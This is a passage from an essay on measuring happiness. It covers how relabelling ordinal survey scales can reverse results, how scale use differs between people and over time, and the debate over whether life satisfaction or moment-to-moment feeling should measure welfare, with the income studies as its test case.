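The last finding affects much of the evidence on how people adapt. If Ruth's life improves after she answers 8, she may answer 8 again, because she can imagine things getting better still and wants to leave room for that. Fabian and colleagues call this change in what a number means scale norming, and they suspect it explains some of what looks like adaptation. For example, people with spinal cord injuries appear to return to nearly their earlier level of satisfaction, but they have higher rates of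 depression and suicide and would pay a lot for treatment. We can't tell from scores alone whether such people feel better or have changed what they mean by a 7.

The interviews are better evidence that these problems exist than of how common they are. The sample is small, the paper is a first draft, and people may not know how they arrived at a number or may invent an explanation when pressed.

### What follows from a score that tracks

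None of these tests shows that equal numbers mean equal well-being. Suppose Ann and Ben feel exactly the same about their jobs, but Ann calls the feeling an 8 and Ben calls it a 6. Each quits if their rating falls two points below its usual level. Kaiser and Oswald's comparison of people with themselves would find that the ratings predict quitting perfectly, although Ann feels much worse about her job at a 6 than Ben does. Test-retest studies would also miss the difference, since Ann and Ben would each repeat their own number.

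The evidence justifies treating average scores as a guide to whether a group's life has become better or worse, as long as the group is large and researchers ask the same question in the same way. Experiments provide stronger evidence, because random assignment spreads people who use the scale differently evenly between the groups. Random assignment doesn't help if the treatment changes how people use the scale. Someone who quits a job after a coin toss may later have a different idea of what an 8 is, and so may someone who has spent a month without Facebook.

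Using a score to overrule one person's choice is harder to justify. A single drop like Ruth's could easily be noise, so before concluding that she made a mistake, we would want several years of her answers and some account of what she was thinking of when she gave them.

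## Whether numbers on a happiness scale can be averaged and compared

Job ratings can predict who will quit as long as unhappier people give lower numbers. An average also depends on how much lower the numbers are. Let s be how satisfied a person is and r the number they report, so that the reporting function is the g in r = g(s). Researchers see only r. Its average is a good guide to the average of s if three conditions hold, at least roughly:

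- The steps are equal, so moving from 3 to 4 takes as much extra satisfaction as moving from 7 to 8.
- Different people use the scale in the same way, so two people who are equally satisfied give the same number.
- People use the scale in the same way over time, so someone who is as satisfied as last year gives last year's number.

Comparing Germans with short and long commutes, whose reports differ by 0.24 points, assumes that the steps on the scale are equal and that both groups use it the same way. Comparing Ruth's 7 with her earlier 8 assumes that she uses the scale as she did a year ago. Neither comparison requires knowing which number marks a neutral life, though that matters for other uses of the scale.

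### Reversing a result by changing the labels

Suppose a survey offers the answers "not too happy", "pretty happy" and "very happy", and researchers code them as 1, 2 and 3. Everyone in group A answers 2. In group B, 40 percent answer 1 and 60 percent answer 3. Group B's average is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.2, which is higher than group A's average of 2.0.

However, the researchers assigned these numbers to the words that respondents picked. If moving from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" is a much bigger improvement than moving from "pretty happy" to "very happy", numbers such as 0, 2 and 2.5 would describe people's feelings better. These numbers keep the answers in the same order but give group A the higher average.

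| Labels for the three answers | Average of group A | Average of group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 0, 1.2, 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0, 2, 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

The two groups tie in the middle row. Group A has the higher average whenever the lower step is more than one and a half times as large as the upper one, which doesn't seem far-fetched.

Some results survive any relabelling. To find out which, let F(k) be the share of a group that gives answer k or a lower one, and let l(k) be the label for answer k. The gap between the averages is then

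average of B − average of A = Σ [l(k+1) − l(k)] × [F_A(k) − F_B(k)],

where the sum runs over every answer except the highest. The first bracket is the size of a step, which is always positive if the labels keep their order. The sign of the gap can therefore change only if the second bracket is positive at some answers and negative at others. In the example, it is 0 − 0.4 = −0.4 at the lowest answer and 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 at the middle one, so the labels decide who leads.

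Suppose one group's answers split 20, 50 and 30 percent from lowest to highest, and another's split 10, 50 and 40 percent. The first group has more people giving the lowest answer (20 against 10 percent) and more giving either the lowest or the middle answer (70 against 60 percent), so the second group has the higher average under any numerical labels that keep the answers in order.

Researchers could also compare medians, which don't depend on the size of the steps. In the first example, group A's median answer is 2 and group B's is 3 however the steps are spaced. But group B's median would be the same if its unhappy 40 percent were only slightly less happy than the rest, and a government deciding whom to help would want to know how unhappy those people are.

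### Bond and Lang's general argument

Bond and Lang argue in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019) that almost any comparison of average happiness can be reversed. Their argument goes beyond changing the numbers assigned to each answer, because people who give the same answer can differ in how happy they are. One group's "pretty happy" members might all be near the bottom of the range of feelings that answer covers, while another's are near the top.

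Without assumptions about how feelings vary among people who give the same answer, two groups can be ranked by happiness only under very strict conditions. On a three-answer scale, nobody in the happier group may give the lowest answer, nobody in the other group may give the highest, and the share of the happier group giving the highest answer must be at least as large as the share of the other group giving the middle one. Bond and Lang (2018) checked these conditions in the main areas of happiness research in their empirical appendix and never found them satisfied.

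To compare the average happiness of groups, economists usually assume that feelings in each group follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). They then estimate each group's mean and variance from the share of people giving each answer. If the variances are exactly equal, the group with the higher mean will have the higher mean on every scale that keeps the order of feelings. If the variances differ, at least one such scale will reverse the ranking.

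This works by stretching one end of the scale. Let h be happiness on the scale where it follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². On a new scale, each h becomes e^(ch), where c is a positive number. This keeps everyone in the same order but makes differences among very happy people larger than differences among unhappy people. The new average is

e^(cμ + c²σ²/2),

which rises with the variance as well as the mean, because a more varied group has more people at the stretched end. Two groups change places at

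c = 2(μ₁ − μ₂) / (σ₂² − σ₁²).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that happiness is normally distributed in two groups, with a mean of 1.0 and a variance of 1.0 in group 1, and a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 1.44 in group 2. Replacing each value x with e^(cx), where c is positive, stretches the happy end of the scale. The groups' averages are equal at c = 0.4/0.44, or about 0.91. At c = 1, they are 4.48 for group 1 and 4.57 for group 2, so the group with the lower original mean has the higher average. If the group with the higher mean also has the higher variance, researchers can reverse the ranking by stretching the unhappy end instead. Bond and Lang (2014) point out that the reversal doesn't depend on a carefully chosen example, because two estimated variances are practically never identical, and a statistical test can fail to find a difference but can't prove that there is none.

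They applied the method to nine well-known areas of research and could reverse the standard result in each:

- Easterlin's finding that happiness has not risen with national income
- the U-shaped relation between happiness and age
- the trade-off between inflation and unemployment
- rankings of countries by happiness
- the effect of Moving to Opportunity, an American programme that helped poor families move to less poor neighbourhoods
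- the effect of marriage
- the effect of having children
- the apparent decline in women's happiness
- the effect of disability

Some results were much harder to reverse than others. In British data on a seven-point scale, marriage stopped looking beneficial for men at c = 0.32, which makes each step roughly 1.4 times as large as the one below it. Reversing the harm from disability took c = 1.41, which makes each step about four times as large as the one below. For women, the benefit of marriage disappeared only if each step was about a fifteenth of the size of the one below. These reversals can't all hold on the same scale, because the one for women requires steps that shrink and the other two require steps that grow. Bond and Lang conclude that which results a researcher can claim depends on what the researcher believes about how happiness is distributed.

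Bond and Lang tried to show that their scales were reasonable by comparing the skew in happiness the scales produced with the skew in American incomes and wealth. This comparison isn't convincing, because extra income adds less to happiness the more a person already has, so happiness should be much less skewed towards the top than income is.

### Evidence that the steps are roughly equal

Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, accept that reversals are possible and examine when they can occur. Their condition for relabelling extends the formula above to studies that control for other influences. For each answer k, researchers estimate how a factor such as income changes the chance that a person gives answer k or lower. If all these effects have the same sign, no relabelling can reverse the result. If the signs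 differ, the factor moves some people up the scale and others down, and which effect is larger depends on the labels.

In American data on Easterlin's puzzle, whether average happiness rose or fell with income depends on the numbers assigned to the answers. Between 1973 and 2006, as income per person grew, a smaller share of Americans said they were "not too happy", but a smaller share also said they were "very happy". The drop in "very happy" answers was 2.11 times as large as the drop in "not too happy" answers. If the three answers are numbered 1, 2 and 3, average happiness fell slightly with income, though not by a statistically significant amount. It rose with income if the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" is more than 2.11 times as large as the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy".

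Kaiser and Vendrik estimated the real steps between the three answers by matching them to a ten-point question that another survey had asked Americans in 2006. People who were "not too happy" corresponded to an average of 4.14 on the longer scale, "pretty happy" to 7.30, and "very happy" to 9.28. The lower step was about 1.6 times as large as the upper one. That is close to 2.11, the ratio at which the relation changes sign, so the small negative relation could easily be a small positive one. But no set of labels produced a statistically significant rise. The claim that growth did little for average reported happiness in the United States therefore holds under relabelling, though the direction of the small change depends on the labels.

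Bond and Lang did find a significant rise, because they allowed feelings to vary among people who gave the same answer. After Kaiser and Vendrik corrected for correlation between errors in neighbouring years, a significant rise required the upper step of the scale to be about a hundredth the size of the lower one. They also object to reversals that depend on differences among people who give the same answer when the answers themselves all move in one direction. Such a reversal requires people at the far end of the scale to react in the opposite way from everyone else, and the data contain no sign of such people. This objection fairly shifts the burden of proof, but it doesn't show that these people don't exist.

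Reversing a result by relabelling the scale is harder to believe when the scale is longer. With c = 1, each step is about 2.7 times as large as the one below it, so on a scale from 0 to 10 the step from 9 to 10 would be more than 8,000 times as large as the step from 0 to 1. In German data with almost 558,000 observations, Kaiser and Vendrik could reverse the link between income and life satisfaction only when they didn't control for other influences. Even then, each step had to be 24 times as large as the one below it, or about four times as large when they compared people with themselves over time. With their full set of controls, no relabelling reversed the effects of income, unemployment or marriage.

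Direct evidence on how people use scales also suggests that the steps don't differ wildly in size. In an experiment by the Dutch economist Bernard van Praag, people gave a number from 1 to 1,000 to phrases from "very bad" to "very good". Converted to a scale from 0 to 1, "bad" averaged 0.20, "not bad, not good" 0.47, "good" 0.67 and "very good" 0.87. In another Dutch study, people rated their happiness on a continuous slider and on a ten-answer scale. Neighbouring steps on the ten-answer scale mostly differed by less than a factor of two and a half. These results are good evidence against the extreme scales but not against steps that differ by half or so, a difference large enough to reverse the invented example.

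### How often published results survive

Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, tried to find out how uneven the steps are and how much of the published research depends on them. They measure unevenness with

C = √(V / V_max),

where V is the variance of the step sizes and V_max is the largest variance possible on a scale of that length. If all the steps are equal, C is 0. If one step covers the whole scale, C is 1. On a scale from 0 to 10, C would be 0.15 if half the steps were 1.45 points wide and the other half 0.55. In the three-answer example, group A overtakes group B once C passes 0.2, and the labels 0, 2 and 2.5 have a C of 0.6.

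They recruited 1,268 adults in the United Kingdom and estimated C in four ways. The first row of the table compares people who were told to treat all steps as equal with people who weren't. For height and weight, people rated themselves from 0 to 10 and later gave their actual measurements. In the last method, people moved sliders to show how large each step on the satisfaction scale felt to them.

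| Method | Estimated C |
|---|---|
| Instruction to use equal steps | 0.105 |
| Ratings of height | 0.111 |
| Ratings of weight | 0.151 |
| Sliders | 0.105 |

Kaiser and Lepinteur therefore call values of C below 0.15 plausible and values above 0.30 unlikely. The four methods give similar estimates of how uneven the steps are but differ on which steps are larger. Height and weight are also weak stand-ins for satisfaction, since people can see how tall others are. With the sliders, 42 percent of people reported equal steps. That is more than one would expect from the earlier interviews by Fabian and colleagues, perhaps because leaving the sliders alone was the easiest answer.

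The economists then reran 1,610 regressions from 73 papers on well-being in leading economics journals. For each result, they looked for the most evenly spaced scores that would overturn it if assigned to the answer options.

| What new labels can do | Any labels that keep the order | Only labels with C below 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the sign of an estimate | About 60% | 18% |
| Make a statistically significant result insignificant | 24% | 8% |
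| Make an insignificant result significant | 60% | 30% |

The estimates whose signs reversed easily were mostly hard to tell from zero to begin with. Among results significant at the 5 percent level, plausible labels almost never reversed the sign, but they could make 87 percent of those with a p-value between 0.01 and 0.05 insignificant. About 95 percent of results with a p-value below 0.001 stayed significant under any labels that kept the order. Estimates from natural experiments, where a policy change or other outside event created the groups, were also harder to reverse.

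Kaiser and Lepinteur also tested Bond and Lang's concern about how feelings vary among people who give the same answer. After choosing a number, respondents reported where within it they stood. The estimates for characteristics such as income and marriage were nearly the same with this finer measure. However, the test assumes equal steps, and the finer measure is still a self-report on a scale.

In the five leading economics journals, some way of numbering the answers could reverse 41 percent of estimates based on well-being scales, compared with 56 percent for attitudes to risk and 58 percent for trust. An economist who accepts surveys on trust therefore has no special reason to reject surveys on life satisfaction on these grounds.

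#### Why relative sizes are less secure

Policymakers often need to know how much better one thing is than another, and even mildly uneven steps between points on a happiness scale distort that comparison. Nine of the studies included both unemployment and household income. On average, unemployment lowered well-being by 0.39 standard deviations, and a one-unit rise in the logarithm of income raised it by 0.16. The ratio is about 2.4, so a household's income would have to grow by a factor of e^2.4, or about 11, to make up for the effect of unemployment beyond the lost pay.

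That is already a strange price. With plausible labels, the average ratio could be anywhere from about 0 to 10, and a ratio of 10 would mean multiplying income by 22,000. These extremes come from a search for the most awkward labels, so the true ratio is probably much nearer the middle. Still, the search shows that the ratio depends heavily on using the usual labels. The ratio is a trade-off rate, and the surveys of medical students already gave a reason to distrust such rates when they come from well-being data. A ministry could be fairly confident from these studies that unemployment is bad for people, but not that preventing one case is worth a particular sum.

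### Differences between people

All these calculations assume that everyone uses the scale identically, a simplification that the July 2025 draft by Kaiser and Lepinteur makes explicit. Ann and Ben break this assumption because they feel the same about their jobs, but Ann calls the feeling an 8 and Ben calls it a 6.

If the steps are equal for each person, we can write the reporting function as

r = a + b × s,

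where a is how generous a person's scores are and b is how far they spread their answers across the scale. Following the same people over time removes differences in a, because a cancels out when we subtract last year's answer from this year's. It doesn't remove differences in b. If Ann's b is 1 and Ben's is 0.5, the same loss of satisfaction will lower her score by 2 points and his by 1.

Comparisons between groups go wrong when the way people use the scale varies with whatever the researcher is studying. For example, surveys with three possible answers can't show whether men are happier than women or have lower standards for calling themselves happy.

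Bond and Lang could test whether groups use a happiness scale in the same way when the scale had four answers. Such a scale has three thresholds, the points at which a person moves from one answer to the next. They fixed the lowest two at 0 and 1 for every group and estimated the highest separately for each. If two groups use the scale in the same way, their highest thresholds should match. The thresholds did not match in any case they tested, including Bond and Lang's (2016) comparison of disabled and non-disabled people. But the test assumes that feelings follow a bell curve or a simple stretched version of one. If that assumption is wrong, the estimated thresholds could differ even though the groups use the scale in the same way.

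Calibration questions offer a more direct check by asking everyone to rate the same thing, so that differences in the answers reflect differences in how people use the scale. One common type describes an imaginary person's life and asks how satisfied that person is. In *Adjusting for scale-use heterogeneity in self-reported well-being* (2023), Benjamin, Heffetz and co-authors used calibration questions to estimate these differences and correct people's answers about their own lives.

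With two such questions, the basic correction takes one line of arithmetic. Suppose Ann and Ben both rate a hard life and a comfortable life before rating their own. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Hard life | Comfortable life | Own life | Corrected score for own life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 4 | 8 | 7 | (7 − 4) / (8 − 4) = 0.75 |
| Ben | 2 | 6 | 6 | (6 − 2) / (6 − 2) = 1.00 |

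The corrected score measures where a person's own life falls on a scale from the hard life (0) to the comfortable one (1). Ann's raw score is higher than Ben's, but only Ben rates his own life as equal to the comfortable one.

The correction works only if Ann and Ben see the imaginary lives the same way. If the comfortable life belongs to a single man with a large salary, Ben may give it a 6 because he thinks marriage matters more than money. A researcher using the correction would then mistake his values for strict scoring. Questions about something people can see, such as the length of a line, would avoid this problem, but someone who is cautious about calling a line long may not be cautious about calling a life good. Answers to calibration questions also contain random error, so a correction based on two of them will be rough for any one person and more useful for averages across many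 people.

Benjamin and his co-authors' method allows for people stretching and shifting the scale but assumes that its steps are equal. Kaiser and Lepinteur's method allows unequal steps but assumes that everyone uses the scale the same way. Kaiser and Lepinteur suggest combining the two. Until researchers do, neither method can show how results would hold up if both problems occurred together, as they probably do.

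### Changes over time

If people's standards rise as their lives improve, as Fabian and colleagues suspect, the same person's score can mean different things at different times. Suppose that over twenty years of economic growth everyone's satisfaction rises by one point, but everyone also becomes one point stricter in scoring it. The average score won't change, and a researcher will conclude that the growth made nobody happier. Assigning different numbers to the answers can't reveal the mistake, because it comes from the change in standards and not from the spacing between the numbers. Easterlin found a stable average, so his puzzle depends on people's standards as well as on the size of the steps between scores.

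Asking the same calibration questions each year would detect this kind of drift if people always found the imaginary lives equally good. That is doubtful over decades, since a life described as comfortable in 1980 might sound cramped now. Researchers could also ask people to rate their past lives again. If Ruth called her year in the flat an 8 at the time but now gives it a 6, her standards may have risen, in which case her 7 in the house is an improvement. But she may instead remember the flat as worse than it was, because she doesn't want to think she was wrong to leave it.

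## Life satisfaction or moment-to-moment feeling as the measure of welfare

Even if researchers could correct Ruth's answers for the way she uses the scale, they would still have to decide whether to ask about her life as a whole or about her feelings during the day. A ministry that wants to raise happiness scores has to choose between these measures too.

### Adding up a day

In *Objective happiness*, Kahneman (1999) proposed that a person's happiness over a period is the average of how good or bad each moment was. Multiplying that average by the length of the period gives the sum Edgeworth had in mind, in which each feeling counts in proportion to how long it lasts. Kahneman called the result objective because a researcher calculates it from ratings of each moment by a fixed rule, without asking the person to judge the whole period.

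The rule relies on strong assumptions about the ratings. An hour rated 2 must be worth exactly as much as two hours rated 1, and every minute must count the same whenever it falls. The scale also needs a zero, and Kahneman thought the state that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant was a natural one.

Take two invented weekdays in Ruth's life, one in the flat and one in the house. She is awake for sixteen hours on each and rates her feelings from −10 to 10.

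| Part of the day | Flat (hours × feeling) | House (hours × feeling) |
|---|---|---|
| Commuting | 0.5 × −1 = −0.5 | 2 × −3 = −6 |
| Work | 8 × 1 = 8 | 8 × 1 = 8 |
| Time at home | 7.5 × 2 = 15 | 5 × 2 = 10 |
| Last hour, in the garden | none | 1 × 6 = 6 |
| Total | 22.5 | 18 |

The day in the flat was better by Kahneman's rule. With the house, Ruth gains one point at home but loses 5.5 in the car. Where zero falls on the scale makes no difference here, because moving it would change both days' totals by the same amount. It would matter if one period were longer than the other. For example, sleeping an hour less adds to her total if she spends that hour above zero and subtracts if she spends it below.

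### What people remember of a day

Looking back, Ruth would probably rank the two days the other way round. Kahneman and other psychologists found that people's ratings of a past episode come close to the average of its most intense moment and its last moment, which they called the peak-end rule. Ruth's most intense and last moments were both at 2 in the flat and both at 6 in the house, so the rule gives the days scores of 2 and 6. Lengthening the drive by an hour would lower the sum but leave the remembered score at 6.

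In the cold-water experiment of 1993, participants went through the painful minute twice, once on its own and once followed by thirty warmer seconds. The rule takes the average of the worst and last moments. Applied to the participants' average ratings, it gives a remembered pain of 8.4 for the short version, whose worst moment was also its last, and about 7.5 for the long version, the average of 8.4 and 6.5. The long version contained all the pain of the short one and half a minute more, yet most participants chose it when asked which they would rather repeat.

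Kahneman and Riis argue in *Living, and thinking about it* that people judging a past episode have to recall how they felt at different times and then combine those feelings sensibly, and that they make errors in both steps. Saying how one feels now requires neither step.

These errors affect choices as well as surveys, because people often decide whether to repeat something by remembering what it was like. Ruth's refusal to move back to the flat suggests that buying the house was not a mistake, but the evidence is weaker if she is comparing the best hour in the garden with an ordinary evening in the flat and has mostly forgotten the traffic.

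Kahneman's rule can include the pleasure of remembering, so this pleasure need not count against it. Someone who goes on a tiring safari may enjoy telling friends about it for years, and those conversations are also moments with a feeling and a length. The rule gives no weight to a memory that nobody recalls.

### The share of time spent in an unpleasant state

Adding up Ruth's scores for each day assumes that every step on the scale marks an equal difference in feeling. Suppose her hour in the garden should count as 12, because feelings at the top of the scale differ more than their scores do. Her feelings stay in the same order, but the day in the house now totals 24, more than the day in the flat.

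Kahneman and Krueger proposed a measure that avoids this problem, the U-index, the share of time a person spends in an unpleasant state. An episode is unpleasant if the most intense feeling in it is negative. If Ruth rates the drive 4 for frustrated, 3 for tired and 2 for happy, the whole drive counts as unpleasant. Changing the numbers without changing their order doesn't affect this classification, because frustration is still the strongest feeling. If the drive is the only unpleasant part of each day, her U-index is 0.5/16, or about 3 percent, in the flat and 2/16, or 12.5 percent, in the house.

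The index also helps with comparisons between people. Ben scores everything lower than Ann does, but if frustration is the strongest feeling for both of them during a drive, both drives count as unpleasant. The index requires only that each person use the scale in the same way for positive and negative feelings.

The index avoids the assumption of equal steps, but it ignores how strong feelings are once it has classified an episode. An hour of mild irritation counts the same as an hour of agony, and Ruth's hour in the garden counts the same as an hour in front of the television. A treatment that turned severe pain into a dull ache might not change a patient's score. The result also depends on which feelings the questionnaire lists, since adding another negative feeling can increase the number of episodes classified as unpleasant but never reduce it.

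Krueger, Kahneman and three colleagues made the index the centre of a proposal for national accounts of how people spend their time, and tried it with a representative sample of 4,000 Americans. In *Rejoinder* (2009), their reply to critics, they said they had not tried to measure every aspect of well-being. It seems right to treat the index as a partial measure. It is good for finding which activities and groups have the most bad time, but a government can't use it to work out how much a good life is worth.

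### Income as the test case

For about a decade, research on income provided the best-known reason to think that the choice of measure matters. *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being* (Kahneman and Deaton 2010) analysed more than 450,000 answers to a daily Gallup survey of Americans in 2008 and 2009. Respondents placed themselves on Cantril's ladder and answered yes or no when asked whether they had experienced feelings such as enjoyment, worry and stress during a lot of the previous day.

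Ladder scores rose steadily with the logarithm of income, so a doubling of income went with about the same rise for poor and rich people. People with household incomes above $120,000 scored 0.23 points higher than people on $90,000 to $120,000, who scored 0.23 points higher than people on $60,000 to $90,000. Feelings improved with income up to the $60,000 to $90,000 band, but were practically the same in the top two groups. Kahneman and Deaton put the threshold at about $75,000, the midpoint of that band, and concluded that high income buys satisfaction with life but not happiness.

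They also compared how strongly other circumstances were linked to each measure. The table gives each link as a multiple of the link with high income, defined here as at least $4,000 a month. People above that line earned about four times as much as those below it.

| Circumstance | Positive feelings yesterday | Ladder |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| College degree | 0.03 | 0.48 |
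| Married | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Caring for an elderly or disabled person | −0.49 | −0.25 |
| Headache | −4.45 | −0.78 |
| Day spent alone | −7.13 | −0.75 |

A government that used the ladder would value a college degree about half as much as a high income, while one that used feelings would give the degree almost no value. Headaches and solitude seem to matter far more for feelings than for the ladder. This may be partly because the survey asked about headaches, solitude and feelings for the same day, while the ladder covers a whole life. Even so, the two measures would lead to quite different priorities.

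#### A million reports by smartphone

Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, used experience sampling to test whether people's feelings stop improving above a certain income. On their phones, 33,391 employed Americans aged 18 to 65 gave 1,725,994 answers to "How do you feel right now?" on a continuous scale from "very bad" to "very good". Average feeling rose linearly with log income, with nearly the same slope up to $80,000 (0.109) as above it (0.110). Life satisfaction also rose, and it correlated more strongly with income (0.17) than feeling did (0.09).

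Killingsworth suspected that yes-or-no questions had produced the earlier plateau. More than 70 percent of the answers from the poorest people in those surveys were at the top of the scale for positive feelings, so richer people had little room to score higher. In his data only 5.5 percent of answers were at the maximum. His sample was not representative, since people chose to take part, and the median age was 33. But their life satisfaction rose with income in the same way as in representative surveys, which is some reassurance about the sample.

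He also found that people's sense of control over their lives accounted for 74 percent of the link between income and feeling. Money may make people feel better by giving them more control. People who feel good for other reasons may also feel more in control, and a survey at one point in time can't separate these explanations.

#### The joint reanalysis

Kahneman and Killingsworth then agreed to resolve the contradiction together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers reanalysed the smartphone data in *Income and emotional well-being* (2023). They suspected that feelings stopped improving at some income for an unhappy minority but kept improving for a happier majority.

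They tested this with quantile regression, which estimates how a chosen point in the happiness distribution changes with income, rather than how the average changes. One such point is the level of happiness that 15 percent of people at each income fall below. They adjusted the earlier threshold for inflation, to about $100,000, and compared the slopes on either side.

At the 15th percentile of happiness, the slope of happiness against income was 1.90 below $100,000 and 0.34 above it, which was indistinguishable from zero. At the 30th percentile the slopes were 1.33 and 1.21, so there was no flattening. At the 85th percentile happiness rose faster above $100,000 than below. Killingsworth saw a straight line because the flattening at the bottom and the acceleration at the top cancelled out in his averages.

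The three researchers concluded that Kahneman and Deaton had measured unhappiness without realising it. At high incomes, people gave 89 percent of the possible positive answers, so the questions could pick out the few who felt bad but couldn't distinguish contented people from very happy ones. The researchers compared the questions to a dementia test, which can't show who is clever because nearly every healthy person passes it. Deaton did not take part in the reanalysis.

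The paper explained why the two studies differed and corrected the claim that income above $75,000 does nothing for most people's feelings. It also showed that the effect of income is small. Median happiness differed by about five points on a 100-point scale between household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000, or a little over one point for each doubling of income.

#### Objections and later studies

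The claim about the unhappy minority is less secure. Rohrer and Wenz (2024), in *Inappropriate causal assumptions underlie Killingsworth, Kahneman, and Mellers’ conclusions*, point out that quantile regression doesn't follow a group of unhappy people as their income rises. Suppose one unhappy person on $40,000 has debts and another has lost a child. With $200,000 the first might no longer be among the least happy, while the second still would be. The flat line shows that the least happy people with high incomes feel about as bad as the least happy on $100,000, which doesn't mean that more money would fail to help the unhappy. The joint paper also didn't account for other differences between rich and poor people.

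Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, objects that the researchers took the $100,000 threshold from the earlier study instead of estimating it. Their method fits a separate line on each side of the threshold, and the lines needn't meet, so it allows the happiness of the unhappy to jump at $100,000, which nobody had proposed. Bennedsen (2024), in *Income and emotional well-being*, estimated the threshold from the data and found that emotional well-being stopped rising at around $200,000. He calls this only some evidence, since his method relies on other assumptions. Data on feelings above that level are limited, as only about 9 percent of Killingsworth's participants had household incomes over $200,000.

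*Money and Happiness* (2024), a later paper by Killingsworth, compared 33,269 Americans with two groups of wealthy people, one of 49 and one of 2,129. The wealthy were substantially happier, which looks like a reply to Bennedsen. But according to ZME Science's *Money does buy happiness*, the surveys asked people to rate their life satisfaction from 1 to 7. So feelings could level off at $200,000 while satisfaction keeps rising, which would be Kahneman and Deaton's original pattern at a much higher income. Killingsworth published the paper himself, without peer review, according to Xataka On's *To No One’s Surprise, a Recent Study Has Revealed That Money Does*.

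Studies with other measures of feeling also disagree. *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness, but Are Richer People Less Happy* cites analyses of American time-use data and a German household survey that found no link between income and daily happiness. *Economic development and emotional well-being* used data from 33 European countries over time and found that feelings improved as the countries grew richer. It used several graded questions about feelings, where earlier work had used cruder ones. *Social status and the relationship between income rank and well-being* found that, across 109 nations, a person's rank in the income distribution predicted positive and negative feelings, and the amount of income did not improve the prediction once rank was included. If only rank mattered, general growth could not make the average person feel better, which doesn't fit easily with the European result.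 Neither of these two studies was an experiment.

In Knowledge at Wharton's *Can money buy happiness for millionaires*, Killingsworth said that the continued rise in happiness with income counts against the worry that people aren't chasing what really makes them happy. It is only slight evidence against that worry, because a gain of one point in a hundred from doubling one's income would hardly make up for a much longer commute or many more hours at work, and these studies don't measure what people gave up to earn more.

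The income studies therefore support only a difference of degree between the measures, with income about twice as strongly correlated with life satisfaction as with moment-to-moment feeling. They no longer support the view that money improves people's judgements of their lives but does nothing for their feelings. The measures disagree more about circumstances such as pain and isolation, and the reanalysis did not affect that disagreement.

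### Arguments about life satisfaction

The main argument for measuring welfare by life satisfaction is that each person sets the standard. Replication Index, a blog on psychological research, explains that people asked how satisfied they are with their lives judge by their own values, which may be moral for one person and a matter of pleasure and pain for another. A researcher who adds up feelings instead decides for everyone that feelings are what count. Life satisfaction also matches people's choices more closely than momentary feelings do, as the surveys of Denver patients and medical students found.

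The British economist Richard Layard did much to bring happiness into his country's policy debates. In his 2005 book *Happiness*, he defended Bentham's view that what matters is feeling good, but in his later work on policy he has mostly used life satisfaction as the measure, partly because it lets people judge their own lives.

An overall judgement can also reflect information that a person learns later. Suppose Ruth enjoys a weekly dinner with a friend and learns a year later that he was passing on everything she told him. She might no longer count those evenings as a good part of her life. The sum of her feelings would include her distress on finding out, but the dinners would keep their high scores.

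A life-satisfaction question gives a respondent a few seconds to judge her whole life, so whatever is on her mind can weigh too heavily, as politics did when Gallup asked about it first. Her standards for an 8 may rise as her life improves. She may also forget ordinary days, which would explain why headaches and solitude count for so little on the ladder. Defenders can reply that people may care more about their careers than about headaches. That is probably true of occasional headaches, but it is much less plausible for someone who is in pain every week and has got so used to it that she no longer thinks of it when an interviewer calls.

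In *The Pursuit of Unhappiness* (2008), the American philosopher Dan Haybron objects to life satisfaction as a measure of welfare because people can reasonably be satisfied with lives that are going badly. Someone who is seriously ill may think it right to be grateful for what she has, or may compare herself with people who are worse off, and rate her satisfaction 8 out of 10. Her answer is sincere, but it expresses her attitude to her life more than it describes how well she is doing.

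### Arguments about feelings

People who have never considered whether their lives are a success, including young children, can still say whether they are in pain. Kahneman and Sugden (2005), in *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation*, explored using measured feelings instead of people's preferences to judge public projects. People underestimate how far they will adapt, and they exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about, which Kahneman and Sugden call the focusing illusion. If an interviewer asks what someone would pay for a quieter street, that person is thinking about noise and will probably name a higher price than the noise deserves. Measuring how people feel during the day on quiet and noisy streets avoids this exaggeration.

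Measuring feelings doesn't avoid every problem with satisfaction scores, because people may also become stricter about how they turn a feeling into a number. A record of feelings also doesn't settle whether life is going well for the woman whose family never let her take a job, since she may feel fine all day.

The usual objection to measuring welfare by moment-to-moment feeling is that it leaves out meaning. People knowingly take on years of tiring work to become surgeons, or look after a parent through a long illness, and wouldn't agree that every unpleasant hour made their lives worse. Kahneman partly anticipated this objection in 1999, when he wrote that a purely hedonic idea of a moment's value would be inadequate. The behavioural scientist Paul Dolan goes further. In *Happiness by Design* (2014), he defines happiness as experiences of pleasure and purpose over time. By this definition,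 a nurse can have a good hour on a difficult ward if the work feels worthwhile as she does it.

Dolan's version is an improvement, but it covers only purpose that people feel. The surgeon in training may feel nothing except tired for most of a night shift, and find the purpose when she thinks about why she is there. Dolan's version also requires deciding how much pleasure an hour of purpose is worth, and people might disagree about that.

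Asking about life as a whole does not guarantee that the answers will reflect meaning either. In Kahneman and Deaton's data, people with children at home reported much more stress than others of similar income, age and marital status, and also placed themselves slightly lower on the ladder. If having children gives people's lives meaning, this did not raise their ladder ratings on balance. Because such ratings can miss meaning, the OECD has a separate question about whether the things people do are worthwhile.

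Haybron thinks happiness is a person's emotional condition, including lasting moods and how easily small things upset or cheer them, so he accepts neither measure as it stands. On his view, eating a biscuit adds a little to the sum of pleasures without making anyone happier, while an underlying anxiety affects happiness even in hours when the person doesn't feel it. Experience sampling was designed to record moments, but over several weeks it can pick up some of this emotional condition.

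### Kahneman's change of mind

Kahneman eventually moved away from his own proposal. In a 2018 interview with the journalist Amir Mandel, he said it was much more important for people to be satisfied with the story they tell about their lives. He still thought the quality of their moments mattered, but he had developed tools for improving something most people weren't interested in.

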